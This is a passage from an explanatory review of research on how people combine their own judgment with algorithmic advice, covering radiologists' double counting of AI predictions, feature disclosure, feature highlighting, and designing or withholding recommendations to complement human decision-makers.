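Having the clinical history reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' verdict by 4 percent. This small effect is direct evidence that radiologists have useful information that the algorithm lacks. The estimate may slightly overstate the history's value, because the specialists who set the standard had read the same notes. Having the history did not noticeably change how useful the algorithm's predictions were.

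Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the disappointing result. Agarwal and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference. The participants also agreed with the specialists about as often as the patients' original hospital radiologists did. Few participants distrusted the algorithm. In a survey afterwards, 16 percent thought it was inaccurate, and 13 percent thought it was unlikely to be helpful in practice.

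### Which cases the advice helped and harmed

The average effect was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the algorithm put the chance of an abnormality below 20 percent, seeing its prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to those of the specialists. When its prediction was in the middle of the range, seeing it made their probability estimates less accurate and their treatment decisions worse. Very high predictions were too rare to support a conclusion.

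The results also varied with what the radiologist thought without the algorithm. Advice helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the abnormality was absent.

Part of this second pattern may be due to noise. A radiologist who gives a probability of 3 percent on one reading will tend to give a higher one on another, with or without an algorithm, because there is little room below 3. If the abnormality is absent, the second reading will look less accurate. Likewise, someone who says 50 percent on one reading will often give a probability further from 50 on the next. Comparing cases by the algorithm's prediction is safer, because that prediction is the same whether or not the radiologist sees it.

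The radiologists lost accuracy in the middle of the range, which would not happen to an ideal user or to someone whose only mistake was giving the algorithm too little weight. They must have made another mistake, either giving the advice too much weight or counting evidence twice.

### How much weight the radiologists gave each source

To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's final probability with the one an ideal user would have reached. They used a version of Bayes' rule with a weight on each source:

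final log odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

An ideal user has b = 1 and d = 1, and she calculates the likelihood ratio given what she has already seen. Unlike the weight on the algorithm in the demand experiment, these weights apply to evidence on a logarithmic scale and need not add up to 1.

The researchers fitted the formula under three assumptions about overlap. They measured misfit with the J-statistic, which is lower when a model matches the radiologists' answers better.

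| How the radiologist treats the AI's prediction | b | d | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of her own evidence | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allowing for overlap within each abnormality | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allowing for overlap across all abnormalities | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The model with no allowance for overlap fits much better than the other two. In all three, the radiologists give the algorithm's evidence much less weight than their own, so the finding of under-response holds whichever model is right. The size of the under-response does depend on the model, since b is twice as high in the third as in the first.

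Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20 percent, and the algorithm's prediction is six times as common among patients who have the abnormality as among those who don't. If the prediction is based entirely on evidence she hasn't considered, she should raise her estimate to 60 percent. With a weight of 0.26 on the algorithm's prediction and 0.88 on her own estimate, she goes only to 32 percent, so she responds too little to the new evidence. If the algorithm has only picked up a shadow she has already taken into account, she should stay at 20 percent. The same weights still take her to 32 percent, so she responds too much to evidence she has already used.

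This error resembles the one in constant weighting. The participants in the demand experiment gave too little weight to information that only they had, and the radiologists counted shared information as if it were new. In both experiments, people combined two conclusions without considering what information each was based on.

### Moving in the wrong direction

Double counting can also lead a radiologist to raise her estimate when she should lower it. Suppose that 15 percent of patients have an abnormality, and the algorithm predicts a 30 percent chance of one for a particular patient. If she knows nothing else about the patient, that prediction is cause for concern, because it is twice the usual rate.

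The radiologist, however, has already looked at the X-ray and put the chance at 40 percent. When an X-ray looks that suspicious and the abnormality is real, the algorithm usually predicts well above 30 percent. Suppose that, among patients with X-rays this suspicious, the algorithm predicts 30 percent half as often for those who have the abnormality as for those who don't. The prediction should then lower her estimate from 40 to 25 percent. If she instead treats it as a separate warning and uses the weights above, her estimate rises to 47 percent.

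The radiologists' answers show this pattern. When the algorithm's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, they gave a higher probability on average with the prediction than without it. An ideal user would have given a lower probability with the prediction, as would someone who gave the algorithm too little weight but allowed correctly for overlap.

Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by how ignoring overlap would affect each one. In the table below, a negative number means that advice moved the stated probability, on a scale from 0 to 1, closer to the specialists' verdict.

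| Effect of ignoring overlap | Share of readings | Change observed | Change for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. The ideal user's changes add up to an improvement of about 0.08, which is large compared with the radiologists' average distance of 0.22 from the verdict. The radiologists therefore missed much of the algorithm's potential benefit because of how they used it.

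The preferred model predicts the right direction for all three groups but underestimates the size of the changes. For example, it predicts an improvement of 0.018 for the readings where advice should help most, but the actual improvement was 0.095. A model without double counting predicts 0.143 for that group, which is closer, but it wrongly predicts an improvement for the other two. The grouping also uses each radiologist's reading without the algorithm, so noise in those readings may exaggerate the observed differences.

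### Other explanations

A radiologist who fears being sued over a missed diagnosis might raise her estimate after a worrying prediction but not lower it after a reassuring one. Agarwal and colleagues tested a simple model of this behavior, in which the radiologist reports the higher of her own probability and the algorithm's. This model fits less well than their preferred one, and it cannot explain why radiologists lowered their estimates when the algorithm gave an abnormality a very low probability.

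It is harder to rule out that radiologists misread the algorithm's scale. In the largest group of radiologists, its predictions averaged about 31 percent, but the specialists found the two kinds of abnormality in only about 15 percent of cases. If the predictions ran too high, one of 30 percent might not have indicated a raised risk, and a radiologist who took it at face value would have raised her estimate without double counting. The fitted models use how often abnormalities actually occurred with each prediction, so they assume that radiologists read the scale correctly. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim to know whether the errors come from faulty reasoning or from misunderstanding the predictions.

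They also did not preregister this part of the analysis, although they did preregister the experiment and its two main categories. The evidence that advice failed to help on average, and did harm in the middle of the range, is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of how the radiologists reasoned.

Telling people which inputs the algorithm uses is unlikely to solve the problem. The radiologists knew that the algorithm used only the X-ray, and they had studied 50 example images with its predictions before starting, so they could tell that the clinical history was new information. It is much harder to tell which features of a shared image the algorithm responded to, and a list of inputs doesn't help with that.

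Individual results also varied, with 48 percent of radiologists doing better with the algorithm than without it. According to Yu and colleagues' 2024 analysis of the same experiment, neither experience nor accuracy without help reliably predicts who will benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite more promising 2026 work by Martin, which found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy.

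## Telling people what the algorithm takes into account

The bread manager can adjust properly for the street fair only if she knows that the software has left it out, and she can't tell this from a proposal of 200 rolls alone. While she is unsure, it makes sense for her to adjust for only part of the fair's effect.

A list of the software's inputs removes that doubt. If the software uses past sales, the day of the week, the price and the weather forecast, she should allow for the fair in full. She should add nothing for that weekend's heatwave, which she might otherwise have counted twice.

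Feature disclosure, which research papers call feature transparency, means telling users which inputs an algorithm uses. It can help even if nobody can explain how the model turns those inputs into a prediction. The manager has to work out whether the software takes the fair into account and how many rolls the fair is worth. A list of inputs shows whether the software accounts for fairs. If it doesn't, even seeing the model's formula wouldn't help the manager estimate the number of rolls, because the formula contains no figure for the effect of a fair.

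A list can still mislead her. If the fair takes place on the same Saturday every year, last year's sales already include part of its effect, even though no input is called "fair". An input on the list may also be out of date, for example if the software last fetched the weather forecast on Monday.

### One sentence about the inputs

The second experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested one-sentence disclosures on 521 people who predicted demand with an algorithm's help. According to the 2022 draft, some participants read which input the algorithm used, others read how many past cases it had learned from, and the rest read neither. The two disclosures help in different ways. A large number of past cases is a reason to trust an algorithm in general, but doesn't show which products it will get wrong.

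Feature disclosure reduced prediction error by 25 percent, even though the model itself remained a black box. A regression in the draft implies roughly these weights on the algorithm:

| | Private information mattered little | Private information mattered much |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Feature disclosure | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Without disclosure, people already gave the algorithm slightly more weight for products where they had little to add than for products where they had a lot. Disclosure raised the first weight and lowered the second, tripling the gap from 0.09 to 0.27. If the two kinds of product were equally common, the average weight would be 0.325 without disclosure and 0.315 with it, so measuring only how closely people followed the algorithm overall would have shown almost no effect.

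A weight of 0.45 is still far from following the algorithm by default. Take the two products from the earlier example and a participant whose own estimate is always 10 too low. With the no-disclosure weights, she would be off by 8.5 units when her private information is small (B = 8) and by 28.2 when it is large (B = 100). With the feature-disclosure weights, she would be off by 8.2 and 21.7. Nearly all of the improvement is on the second product. On the first, she would have been off by only 6 units if she had accepted the algorithm's prediction.

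So people who learn what the algorithm lacks still seem to start from their own estimate and mix in the advice. They can read a list of the algorithm's inputs without learning to start from its prediction and change it only for what is missing. In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to get participants to adjust the prediction in this way instead of averaging, and prediction error fell by 34 percent.

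### Explaining how the algorithm works

Organisations often disclose more than a list of inputs because they hope that people who understand an algorithm will follow it more. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) describes an equipment manufacturer that explained its spare-parts planning tool to users for this reason. Planners in more than 80 national branches now use the tool and say they like the transparency, but that doesn't show whether they follow its advice more often.

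The researchers first asked 450 undergraduates in an operations management class whether they would want to know how an algorithm reached its advice, and about 95 percent said yes. Students in the class then chose which spare parts to stock for 15 different sets, subject to a weight limit. The algorithm ranked parts by value per unit of weight and added them from the top until it reached the limit. Everyone received the same advice, but only one group received an explanation of the method. That group followed the advice less often, even though the advice was the best possible in this exercise.

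The main experiment tested whether the effect of explaining an algorithm depends on the algorithm's complexity. Participants saw ten periods of past demand for each of ten products, forecast the eleventh, received an algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own. One group read no explanation of the algorithm, a second read about a simple algorithm, and a third read about a complex one. All three groups received the same algorithmic forecasts. Explaining the simple algorithm made participants use its advice less, while explaining the complex one made them use it more.

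Participants' opinions of the method help to explain this. Haubitz and colleagues asked those who had read an explanation whether the algorithm's complexity suited the task. People who thought it too simple used its advice much less. Thinking it too complex made no significant difference, so users apparently do not need to understand a sophisticated method fully to accept its advice. But participants answered after making their final forecasts, so some who had ignored the advice may have justified this by calling the algorithm too simple. This result is also more exploratory than the comparison between groups, because the researchers had made no firm prediction about individual opinions.

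A method's simplicity was a poor reason to reject it here. Demand for each product varied around a constant average, with a standard deviation of 30 percent of that average. If the periods are independent, forecasting with the plain average of ten past periods gives a typical error less than 5 percent larger than forecasting with the true average. A more sophisticated method could not do much better, and participants had only the same demand history to work from.

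Listing an algorithm's inputs is meant to help people depart from the advice in the right cases, so lower use of the advice can be a success. These results therefore don't count against listing them. In the second experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people who learned that the algorithm used a single input gave its advice more weight where they had little to add, which general disappointment with the algorithm would not easily explain. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, a designer who worries that users will look down on a simple formula can list its inputs without explaining the arithmetic.

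### Choosing which facts to show in each case

A list of an algorithm's inputs is the same for every case. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study a tool that instead selects a few facts from each case and makes no recommendation. For example, it might show a hiring manager five facts from a job application. The algorithm processes the whole application, but it can show no more than a fixed number of facts because the manager has limited time.

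People can combine their private information with facts more easily than with a score, because they can see which facts they already knew and avoid counting them twice. Itemised advice has the same advantage in the model by Amin and colleagues.

A tool's choice of which facts to show can itself carry information. Guo and Spiess consider two kinds of reader. A sophisticated reader knows the selection rule and draws conclusions from what the tool has left out. A naive reader takes the facts shown at face value and assumes the rest are typical for such cases. Real people are probably somewhere between the two.

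A rule designed for one reader can fail badly with the other. Suppose a house may have a shed worth $1,000 and a garage worth $9,000, all four combinations are equally likely, and the tool can report on only one of the two. It reports on the shed if the house has exactly one of them, and on the garage if it has both or neither. A sophisticated reader can always work out what the house has. For instance, if the tool reports a shed, there must be no garage.

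A naive reader who learns only about the shed has to guess the garage at its average value of $4,500, and is off by $4,500 every time. Over all four combinations, this reader's typical (root mean squared) error is about $3,200. If the tool always reported on the garage, the naive reader would be off by only $500. Under the clever rule, this reader's error grows without limit as the garage becomes more valuable.

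Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. The best rule for sophisticated readers tends to look arbitrary, and finding it is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. For a naive reader, the tool can try each possible set of features, predict what the reader would conclude from it, and show the set that leads to the smallest error. This is still slow for large sets, since there are about 1.9 billion ways to choose 10 features out of 43. A greedy version instead adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that reduces the error most.

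When features are independent and each is either present or absent, the best rule for informing a naive reader is to show whatever is most surprising. Suppose half of all applicants have a degree and 5 percent have won a national prize. A tool that must show the same feature every time should show the degree, because it is the more uncertain of the two. A tool that can choose case by case should mention the prize whenever an applicant has one, and otherwise show whether they have a degree. With each feature scored as 0 or 1, choosing case by case reduces the naive reader's mean squared error from 0.048 to 0.015.

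Showing surprises still works better than a fixed list when there are many features. If each feature is present in 20 percent of cases and the tool can show a tenth of the features, the long-run squared error per feature is 0.144 with a fixed list. Showing surprises lowers it to 0.096 for naive readers and 0.080 for sophisticated ones, who realise that a feature the tool left out is probably absent.

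Showing nothing can even be better. Suppose a patient has condition A, condition B or neither, with equal probability, and the tool can report on only one. If the patient has neither, reporting that A is absent raises a naive reader's estimate for B from one third to one half, which is further from the truth. The problem disappears if the tool can report on both.

Guo and Spiess tested several rules for choosing which features of a home to show, using survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated naive reader tried to infer each home's market value and other characteristics from those features. When up to ten features could be shown, the greedy rule that chose them separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with fixed lists. It even did better than showing all 43 features other than price.

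That last result seems to overstate the benefit in practice. At each step, the greedy rule picks the feature that most reduces the reader's actual error for that home. Half of that error depends on the recorded market value, so the rule selects facts that lead the reader toward a value it was already given. A tool for valuing homes that haven't been priced yet would have to use its own estimate instead, and its advantage would probably be smaller. The simulation also involved no human readers, so it cannot show how people respond to highlighted facts.

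### Highlighting what people have not used

Guo and colleagues, a separate group, did test highlighting on people. Their method starts from SHAP, a common way to explain a prediction by assigning each input a share of the difference between that prediction and the average one. For a house, SHAP might attribute a $7,500 reduction in the predicted price to its age and a $6,200 reduction to a poor quality rating. It doesn't identify which of these the user has already considered. Most people know that old houses tend to be cheaper, so pointing out the age may add nothing to their own estimate.

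The new method, ILIV-SHAP, instead divides the prediction's complementary information among the inputs. This information is what an ideal user could gain from the prediction beyond people's own estimates. Each input is credited with its average contribution to that gain, measured by removing inputs from the prediction in different combinations. Even an input that strongly affects the prediction gets little credit if people already take it into account. The method therefore requires estimates that people made without help. Its highlights reflect what people typically miss, which may differ from what a particular user has missed.

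In the experiment, 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised their estimates after seeing an algorithm's prediction. They saw six features of each house, but the researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the rating of materials and finish. These appeared as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales, so participants could not easily interpret the numbers.

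One algorithm used all six features, and the other used only the four that participants could understand. The researchers added noise to the first algorithm's inputs so that both were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 percent. Because the first algorithm used two features that participants could not understand, it could add more to what they could work out themselves. Some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw the SHAP figures, and some saw the SHAP figures with the most useful inputs highlighted by ILIV-SHAP.

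For the six-feature algorithm, highlighting reduced participants' error more than SHAP alone, which was no better than no explanation. Average error fell by 6.94 percentage points after participants saw the prediction with highlights, about one point more than with SHAP alone (5.88) or no explanation (5.96).

With the four-feature algorithm, however, highlighting seems to have reduced the benefit. Error fell by 5.31 points with highlights, compared with an average of 5.96 points across all three groups that used this algorithm. If the groups were of similar size, the two without highlights averaged about 6.3 points. Highlighting may have drawn participants' attention to features they had already taken into account and led them to count those features again, though the experiment did not test this.

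Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they built the missing information into the task. It also addresses only half of the bread manager's problem. The highlights show where the algorithm has information that people lack, which should help those who ignore good advice, but they do not help anyone notice when the algorithm has missed something, such as a street fair.

### When the inputs are hard to list

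A list of four inputs is easy to read, but if a model has several hundred, designers could instead state what it does not use. "This forecast uses nothing entered after midnight and no information about local events" would be enough for the manager, and it would remain true if the supplier added another fifty sales variables. However, whoever writes the statement has to anticipate the kinds of facts that users are likely to know.

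Telling people that an algorithm analyses the pixels of an image or video reveals very little. Developers can instead measure which visible features the model seems to use. Guo and colleagues did this for a deepfake detector, using judgements that more than 5,000 people had made about the same videos and seven features that earlier researchers had labelled by hand. Adding information about whether a face flickered helped more when it was combined with people's judgements than with the detector's predictions, so the detector had apparently made more use of flickering than people had. The opposite was true of information about whether the video showed someone with dark skin.

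A developer could use such results to advise users, for instance by telling them that the detector already allows for flickering, so they should not lower their trust in a video further because of it. The measurements show which information is missing from the predictions but not why, and Guo and colleagues warn against interpreting the skin-colour label causally. They also did not test whether telling people about the gaps improves their decisions.

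Another way to avoid a long list is to ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes this approach, with the algorithm taking the answer as an input. In a mathematical model, this produces more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast, because people's estimates contain random error.

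The manager's case shows why. Suppose her errors about ordinary Saturday sales have a standard deviation of 20 rolls, and her errors about the effect of the fair have a standard deviation of 10. If the two are independent, the errors in her complete forecast have a standard deviation of about 22 rolls. If she estimates only the fair's effect and leaves ordinary sales to the software, her own errors have a standard deviation of only 10. She still has to know that the software leaves out the fair, but she can be sure of that without knowing what most of its inputs are.

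Language models are harder to describe, because they learn from more text than any user could compare with their own knowledge. The material supplied for a particular case is easier to describe. A medical assistant built on a language model could list the notes and test results it received, and a doctor would see at once that the list leaves out what the patient told her that morning. Such a list is better evidence of what the model lacked than of what it used, since a document can be supplied to the model without affecting its answer.

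Guo and Spiess suggest using a language model to choose which facts to highlight, instead of asking it for a summary. A summary can contain false statements, but a test result copied from the file is as accurate as the file, even if the model chose it for a bad reason. The user can also check it. The model could still leave out important facts, and a system designed to serve someone else's interests could mislead people by showing them only convenient ones. Guo and Spiess argue for this approach but do not test it, since their housing simulation used no language model.

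They also cite 2026 research that takes the opposite approach and trains a language model to search a supervisor's context for information that would complement an existing recommendation. The person then doesn't have to compare what they know with what the algorithm knows. In a shop, such a system might find a mention of the street fair in an email from the council, but if the manager had only heard about the fair from a customer, she would still have to enter it herself.

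## Choosing recommendations with the user's response in mind

A list of inputs helps people make better use of a recommendation. Designers can also adjust the recommendation itself to account for how people respond to it, because the most accurate recommendation does not always lead to the best final decision.

Suppose a doctor reads 60 clear-cut scans and 40 ambiguous ones. On her own, she gets all the clear-cut scans right and half of the ambiguous ones. When she has an algorithm, she barely looks at the clear-cut scans and accepts its answers, but she studies the ambiguous ones and trusts her own reading.

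| | Clear-cut scans right (of 60) | Ambiguous scans right (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Algorithm A alone | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Doctor with A | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Algorithm B alone | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Doctor with B | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Algorithm A is more accurate than Algorithm B, but it lowers the doctor's accuracy because she copies its ten mistakes and ignores its advice where she needs help. Algorithm B does not lower her accuracy. The designer might do better still by withholding A's advice on the clear-cut scans. If the doctor followed its advice on half of the ambiguous ones, she would get 90 scans right.

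### When overriding feels risky

The doctor in this example misjudges when to rely on the algorithm. A recommendation can also distort the decisions of someone who judges the evidence perfectly, if she has something to lose by going against the recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who chooses between a safe action, such as ordering a test, and a risky one, such as sending the patient home. Being wrong hurts her more if she went against the recommendation.

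Suppose a needless test carries a loss of 1 and sending an ill patient home carries a loss of 4. The doctor should order a test when the probability of illness exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent. Now suppose the algorithm recommends a test, and she expects to suffer a further loss of 5 if she sends the patient home and he turns out to be ill. Her threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5), or 10 percent. She will test a patient whose risk she puts at 15 percent, even though that estimate already accounts for the algorithm's advice and is too low to justify a test.

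The institution can impose the extra penalty. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that she followed accepted practice, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the algorithm recommended it. This pressure mostly favours caution. A needless test attracts little attention, and nobody finds out that a rejected applicant would have been excellent or that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

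The loss can also be psychological. In prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose under risk, people compare outcomes with a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. McLaughlin and Spiess take the recommended action as the reference point. If losses count double, sending an ill patient home against advice feels like a loss of 8 instead of 4, and the doctor's threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 8), or 11 percent.

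In either case, the person overrides the recommendation too rarely, and some of her private information never affects the decision. The recommendation can even make decisions worse. If a doctor who is right 90 percent of the time is so afraid of blame that she always follows an algorithm that is right 60 percent of the time, the hospital would be better off without the algorithm.

The paper is theoretical, though it cites a 2023 study by Albright that found recommendations change how judges weigh risks in bail decisions. The paper's prediction that people follow advice too closely seems to conflict with the X-ray experiment, in which radiologists gave the algorithm too little weight. But participants in an experiment aren't sued for missed diagnoses, so laboratory results probably understate the fear of blame.

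### Why the best decision can be poor advice

Even when no one fears blame, an algorithm that recommends the decision it would make alone may give poor advice. McLaughlin and Spiess give a simple example. The doctor and the algorithm each have a score for every patient. The two scores are independent, each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and a patient is ill whenever they add up to at least 1.

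If the algorithm made the decision, it would order a test whenever its score exceeded 0.2, because missing an illness is four times as bad as ordering a needless test. As advice, this rule is not very informative, because the doctor sees "test" for 80 percent of patients. She learns more if the algorithm recommends a test only when its score exceeds 0.5, and she can allow for the harm of a missed illness herself.

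The table shows the expected cost per 100 patients, with a needless test counted as 1. In the last column, the doctor fears blame for ignoring a recommendation to test, which adds the same cost of 5 as before.

| Advice | Doctor without fear of blame | Doctor who fears blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| "Test" above 0.2 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| "Test" above 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| "Test" above two thirds, "don't test" below one third, otherwise no recommendation | 13.3 | 13.6 |

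McLaughlin and Spiess show that when people are reluctant to override a particular recommendation, the designer should usually make it a little less often. For the doctor who is afraid to override a recommendation to test, the best threshold for recommending a test rises from 0.50 to about 0.52. In this example, choosing the right threshold matters much more than the doctor's fear, which would do more damage if the algorithm had much less information than the doctor.

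### When withholding advice helps

The approach in the last row of the table does best for two reasons. First, silence is a third signal, and the doctor learns from it that the algorithm's score is in the middle. Second, silence frees her from blame in those cases, so she can use her own information fully.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that an algorithm with the option of silence can be designed so that it and its user together do at least as well as either would alone. It can stay silent every time if the user is better alone, or recommend its own decision every time if the algorithm is better alone. In the second case, a fearful user overrides the algorithm too seldom, but the overrides she does make still improve the expected result. The guarantee requires that silence carries no blame and that the user interprets the recommendations correctly and shares the designer's aims. Even then,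 the pair may only match the better of the two.

Withholding advice is harder to justify when the doctor would otherwise see a full risk score rather than a bare recommendation. Withholding the score removes information, which can only hurt a doctor who reasons well and has no fear. It can still help a fearful doctor if the algorithm withholds only borderline scores, from which she would have learned little.

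In another of their examples, the algorithm's risk scores are spread evenly between 25 and 75 percent, and a needless test is as bad as a missed illness. Suppose a missed illness feels one and a half times as bad when the score favoured a test. Their formulas imply that the designer should withhold scores between about 43 and 57 percent, which removes about a quarter of the harm that fear causes. Withholding scores between 38 and 62 percent brings no net benefit, and withholding a wider range does more harm than good. Withholding every score would do nearly six times as much harm as the fear does.

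These calculations assume that the doctor knows what silence means. If she thinks it means nothing is wrong, when the designer meant that the algorithm's prediction was uncertain, she may miss an illness she would have caught without any algorithm. Silence may also fail to remove the fear if she knows that the algorithm tends to withhold its scores for high-risk patients.

### Recommendations that complement what people know

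In their later paper on complementarity, McLaughlin and Spiess drop the assumption that people reason well and ask only how each possible recommendation would change the decision. For example, a manager deciding whether to hire an applicant has three potential decisions: what she would do if the algorithm recommended hiring, if it recommended rejection, and if it made no recommendation. Only one of them happens, just as nobody in a medical trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

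With two choices under each of three conditions, there are eight possible patterns. The monotonicity assumption rules out four of them by requiring that a recommendation move the manager only toward the choice it recommends, if at all. In the other four, she either makes the same choice whatever the algorithm recommends or follows any recommendation she gets. The assumption would fail for a manager who looks harder at the file whenever she gets a recommendation, and then rejects applicants she would otherwise have hired.

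If the assumption holds, a recommendation to hire changes the outcome only for applicants whom the manager would hire if advised to but would otherwise reject. The designer should therefore ask whether those applicants are good, whereas an algorithm trained on all applicants estimates how good applicants are in general.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea in an online experiment with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire 25 hypothetical applicants, who were good or bad depending on their role and their personality type. The participant saw only the role, and the algorithm used only the type. Each type had two applicants for engineering, two for sales and one for communications:

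| Role | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Sales | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Communications | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |

Participants could consult this information throughout. Someone who used only the role could get 76 percent of decisions right, and so could an algorithm that used only the type.

The most accurate algorithm recommends hiring type E because three of the five type E applicants are good. But two of those three are engineers, whom participants would hire anyway, and two of the remaining three applicants are bad. An algorithm designed to complement the participants therefore ignores the engineers and recommends rejecting type E. McLaughlin and Spiess also tested two versions that made no recommendation for types B and C.

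| Algorithm | A | B and C | D | E | Ideal user | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 76% | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 84% | 76.2% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 92% | 81.6% |
| Predictive, with silence | Reject | – | Hire | Hire | 92% | 78.8% |
| Complementary, with silence | Reject | – | Hire | Reject | 96% | 80.1% |

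Someone who always followed the complementary algorithm would judge 18 of the 25 applicants correctly (72 percent), compared with 19 (76 percent) for someone who always followed the predictive one. Participants still did about five percentage points better with the complementary algorithm. They also overrode it more often, in 25.6 percent of cases compared with 19.7 percent, mainly because they correctly hired engineers it advised them to reject. The last three algorithms in the table all achieved complementarity by statistically significant margins.

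Complementary recommendations with silence would have been best for an ideal user, but participants did no better with them than with the simpler version that always made a recommendation. When the algorithm was silent, participants had to work out that the applicant was type B or C, and that those types are good in sales but bad in communications. Silence also left more decisions to people without advice, who tended to hire in proportion to their chances of being right instead of always choosing the more likely answer.

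The study's conditions favoured the idea because the researchers knew exactly what participants knew, every engineer was good, and participants could see how each algorithm worked. About 35 percent of those who started the survey failed an initial comprehension question and could not continue. Of the 961 who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their own algorithm wrong, and in that group the differences between algorithms were mostly too uncertain to interpret. The results were stronger among those who answered every question correctly.

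### Learning from people's mistakes

A company designing a hiring tool would rarely know what its managers know. At best it might have records of the decisions they made without the tool and of how good each applicant was. McLaughlin and Spiess derive a "maximin" rule for this situation, which gives the best guaranteed result under stated assumptions. The rule recommends the opposite of the mistakes people usually make.

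The rule needs an assumption about when people follow advice. Let m be the share of managers' rejections in some group of applicants that were mistakes. Suppose a manager is κ times as likely to follow a recommendation to hire when rejection would have been a mistake as when it would have been right. The recommendation then corrects mistakes in proportion to κm and creates new ones in proportion to 1 − m. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it helps when

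m > 1 ÷ (1 + κ)

The same test applies to recommending rejection, with m as the share of hires that were mistakes. If neither share is large enough, the algorithm makes no recommendation. If both are, it makes the one with the larger guaranteed gain. The rule also assumes monotonicity, and that people who receive no recommendation, or don't follow the one they receive, decide at least as well as they would without the tool.

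Of the type A applicants hired by participants who had no algorithm, 43 percent were bad. If people follow good and bad advice equally often (κ = 1), that mistake rate is too low to justify advising against hiring, so the rule makes no recommendation for type A. When κ exceeds about 1.3, the rule recommends rejecting type A and becomes the predictive algorithm. When κ exceeds about 4, it also changes its recommendation for type E from "hire" to "reject" and becomes the complementary algorithm. The company can't estimate κ from records of unaided decisions, so it would have to guess. It would also struggle to measure m, because it rarely finds out how good a rejected applicant would have been.

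A company could instead try several algorithms on randomly chosen cases and keep whichever recommendation works best for each type of applicant. In the hiring experiment, this method selects the predictive algorithm with silence, even though participants got 78.8 percent right with it and 81.6 percent with the complementary algorithm. The method relies on people responding to a recommendation the same way whatever the algorithm recommends in other cases. If they don't, combining the best recommendation for each type may not produce the best algorithm.

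### Advice for people who follow it some of the time

Another approach is to plan for users who follow advice with a certain probability and otherwise do what they would have done anyway. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call such advice adherence-aware and, as McLaughlin and Spiess note, show that the best advice can differ from the best decision in a Markov decision process. This is a model of a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation in which the next is made.

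When advice covers a single decision and people ignore it at random, the designer should still recommend the best action, because that gives the best result whenever they follow it. When advice covers several steps, the designer must consider what happens if someone follows the first recommendation and ignores the second.

Suppose a two-dose treatment is worth 100 if the patient completes it and −20 if he stops after the first dose, while a single-dose treatment is worth 60. If he has taken the first dose and follows the advice to take the second with probability q, the two-dose treatment is worth

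100q − 20(1 − q) = 120q − 20

The two-dose treatment is worth more than the single dose, which is worth 60, only if the probability q that the patient follows the advice is above two thirds. For a patient who follows advice half the time, the two-dose treatment is worth 40, so the algorithm should recommend the single dose.

The approach suits cases where people ignore advice because they forget or are too busy. It is less suitable for a manager with private information, because a single probability of adherence doesn't distinguish her best-justified overrides from lapses. In the hiring experiment, participants were much more likely to override a recommendation to reject an engineer, which an average adherence rate would hide.

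### Learning when to advise

An algorithm can also use a person's initial judgment to determine whether to give advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online workers, who each estimated the risk that 50 criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. For each defendant, participants first gave an estimate in steps of 10 percentage points. A model then determined whether to show them the prediction of a separate risk algorithm. Participants who saw the prediction could revise their estimate.

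The researchers trained this second model on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment to identify when the algorithm's prediction was likely to be closer to the truth than the person's estimate. The model showed the prediction in 37 percent of cases, and the decision to show or withhold it was right in 74 percent of cases. Other groups never saw the prediction, always saw it, saw it at random times, or saw it exactly when it was closer to the truth.

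| When participants saw the prediction | Mean squared error | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 | 44.0 |
| At random times | 0.245 | 42.2 |
| Always | 0.230 | 42.2 |
| When the model chose | 0.219 | 37.8 |
| Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 0.175 | 34.7 |

Learned timing was better than constant advice on both measures, but random timing was not. Withholding advice therefore helps only if the algorithm withholds it in the right cases. The algorithm alone still had a lower mean squared error, about 0.20, than participants with learned timing.

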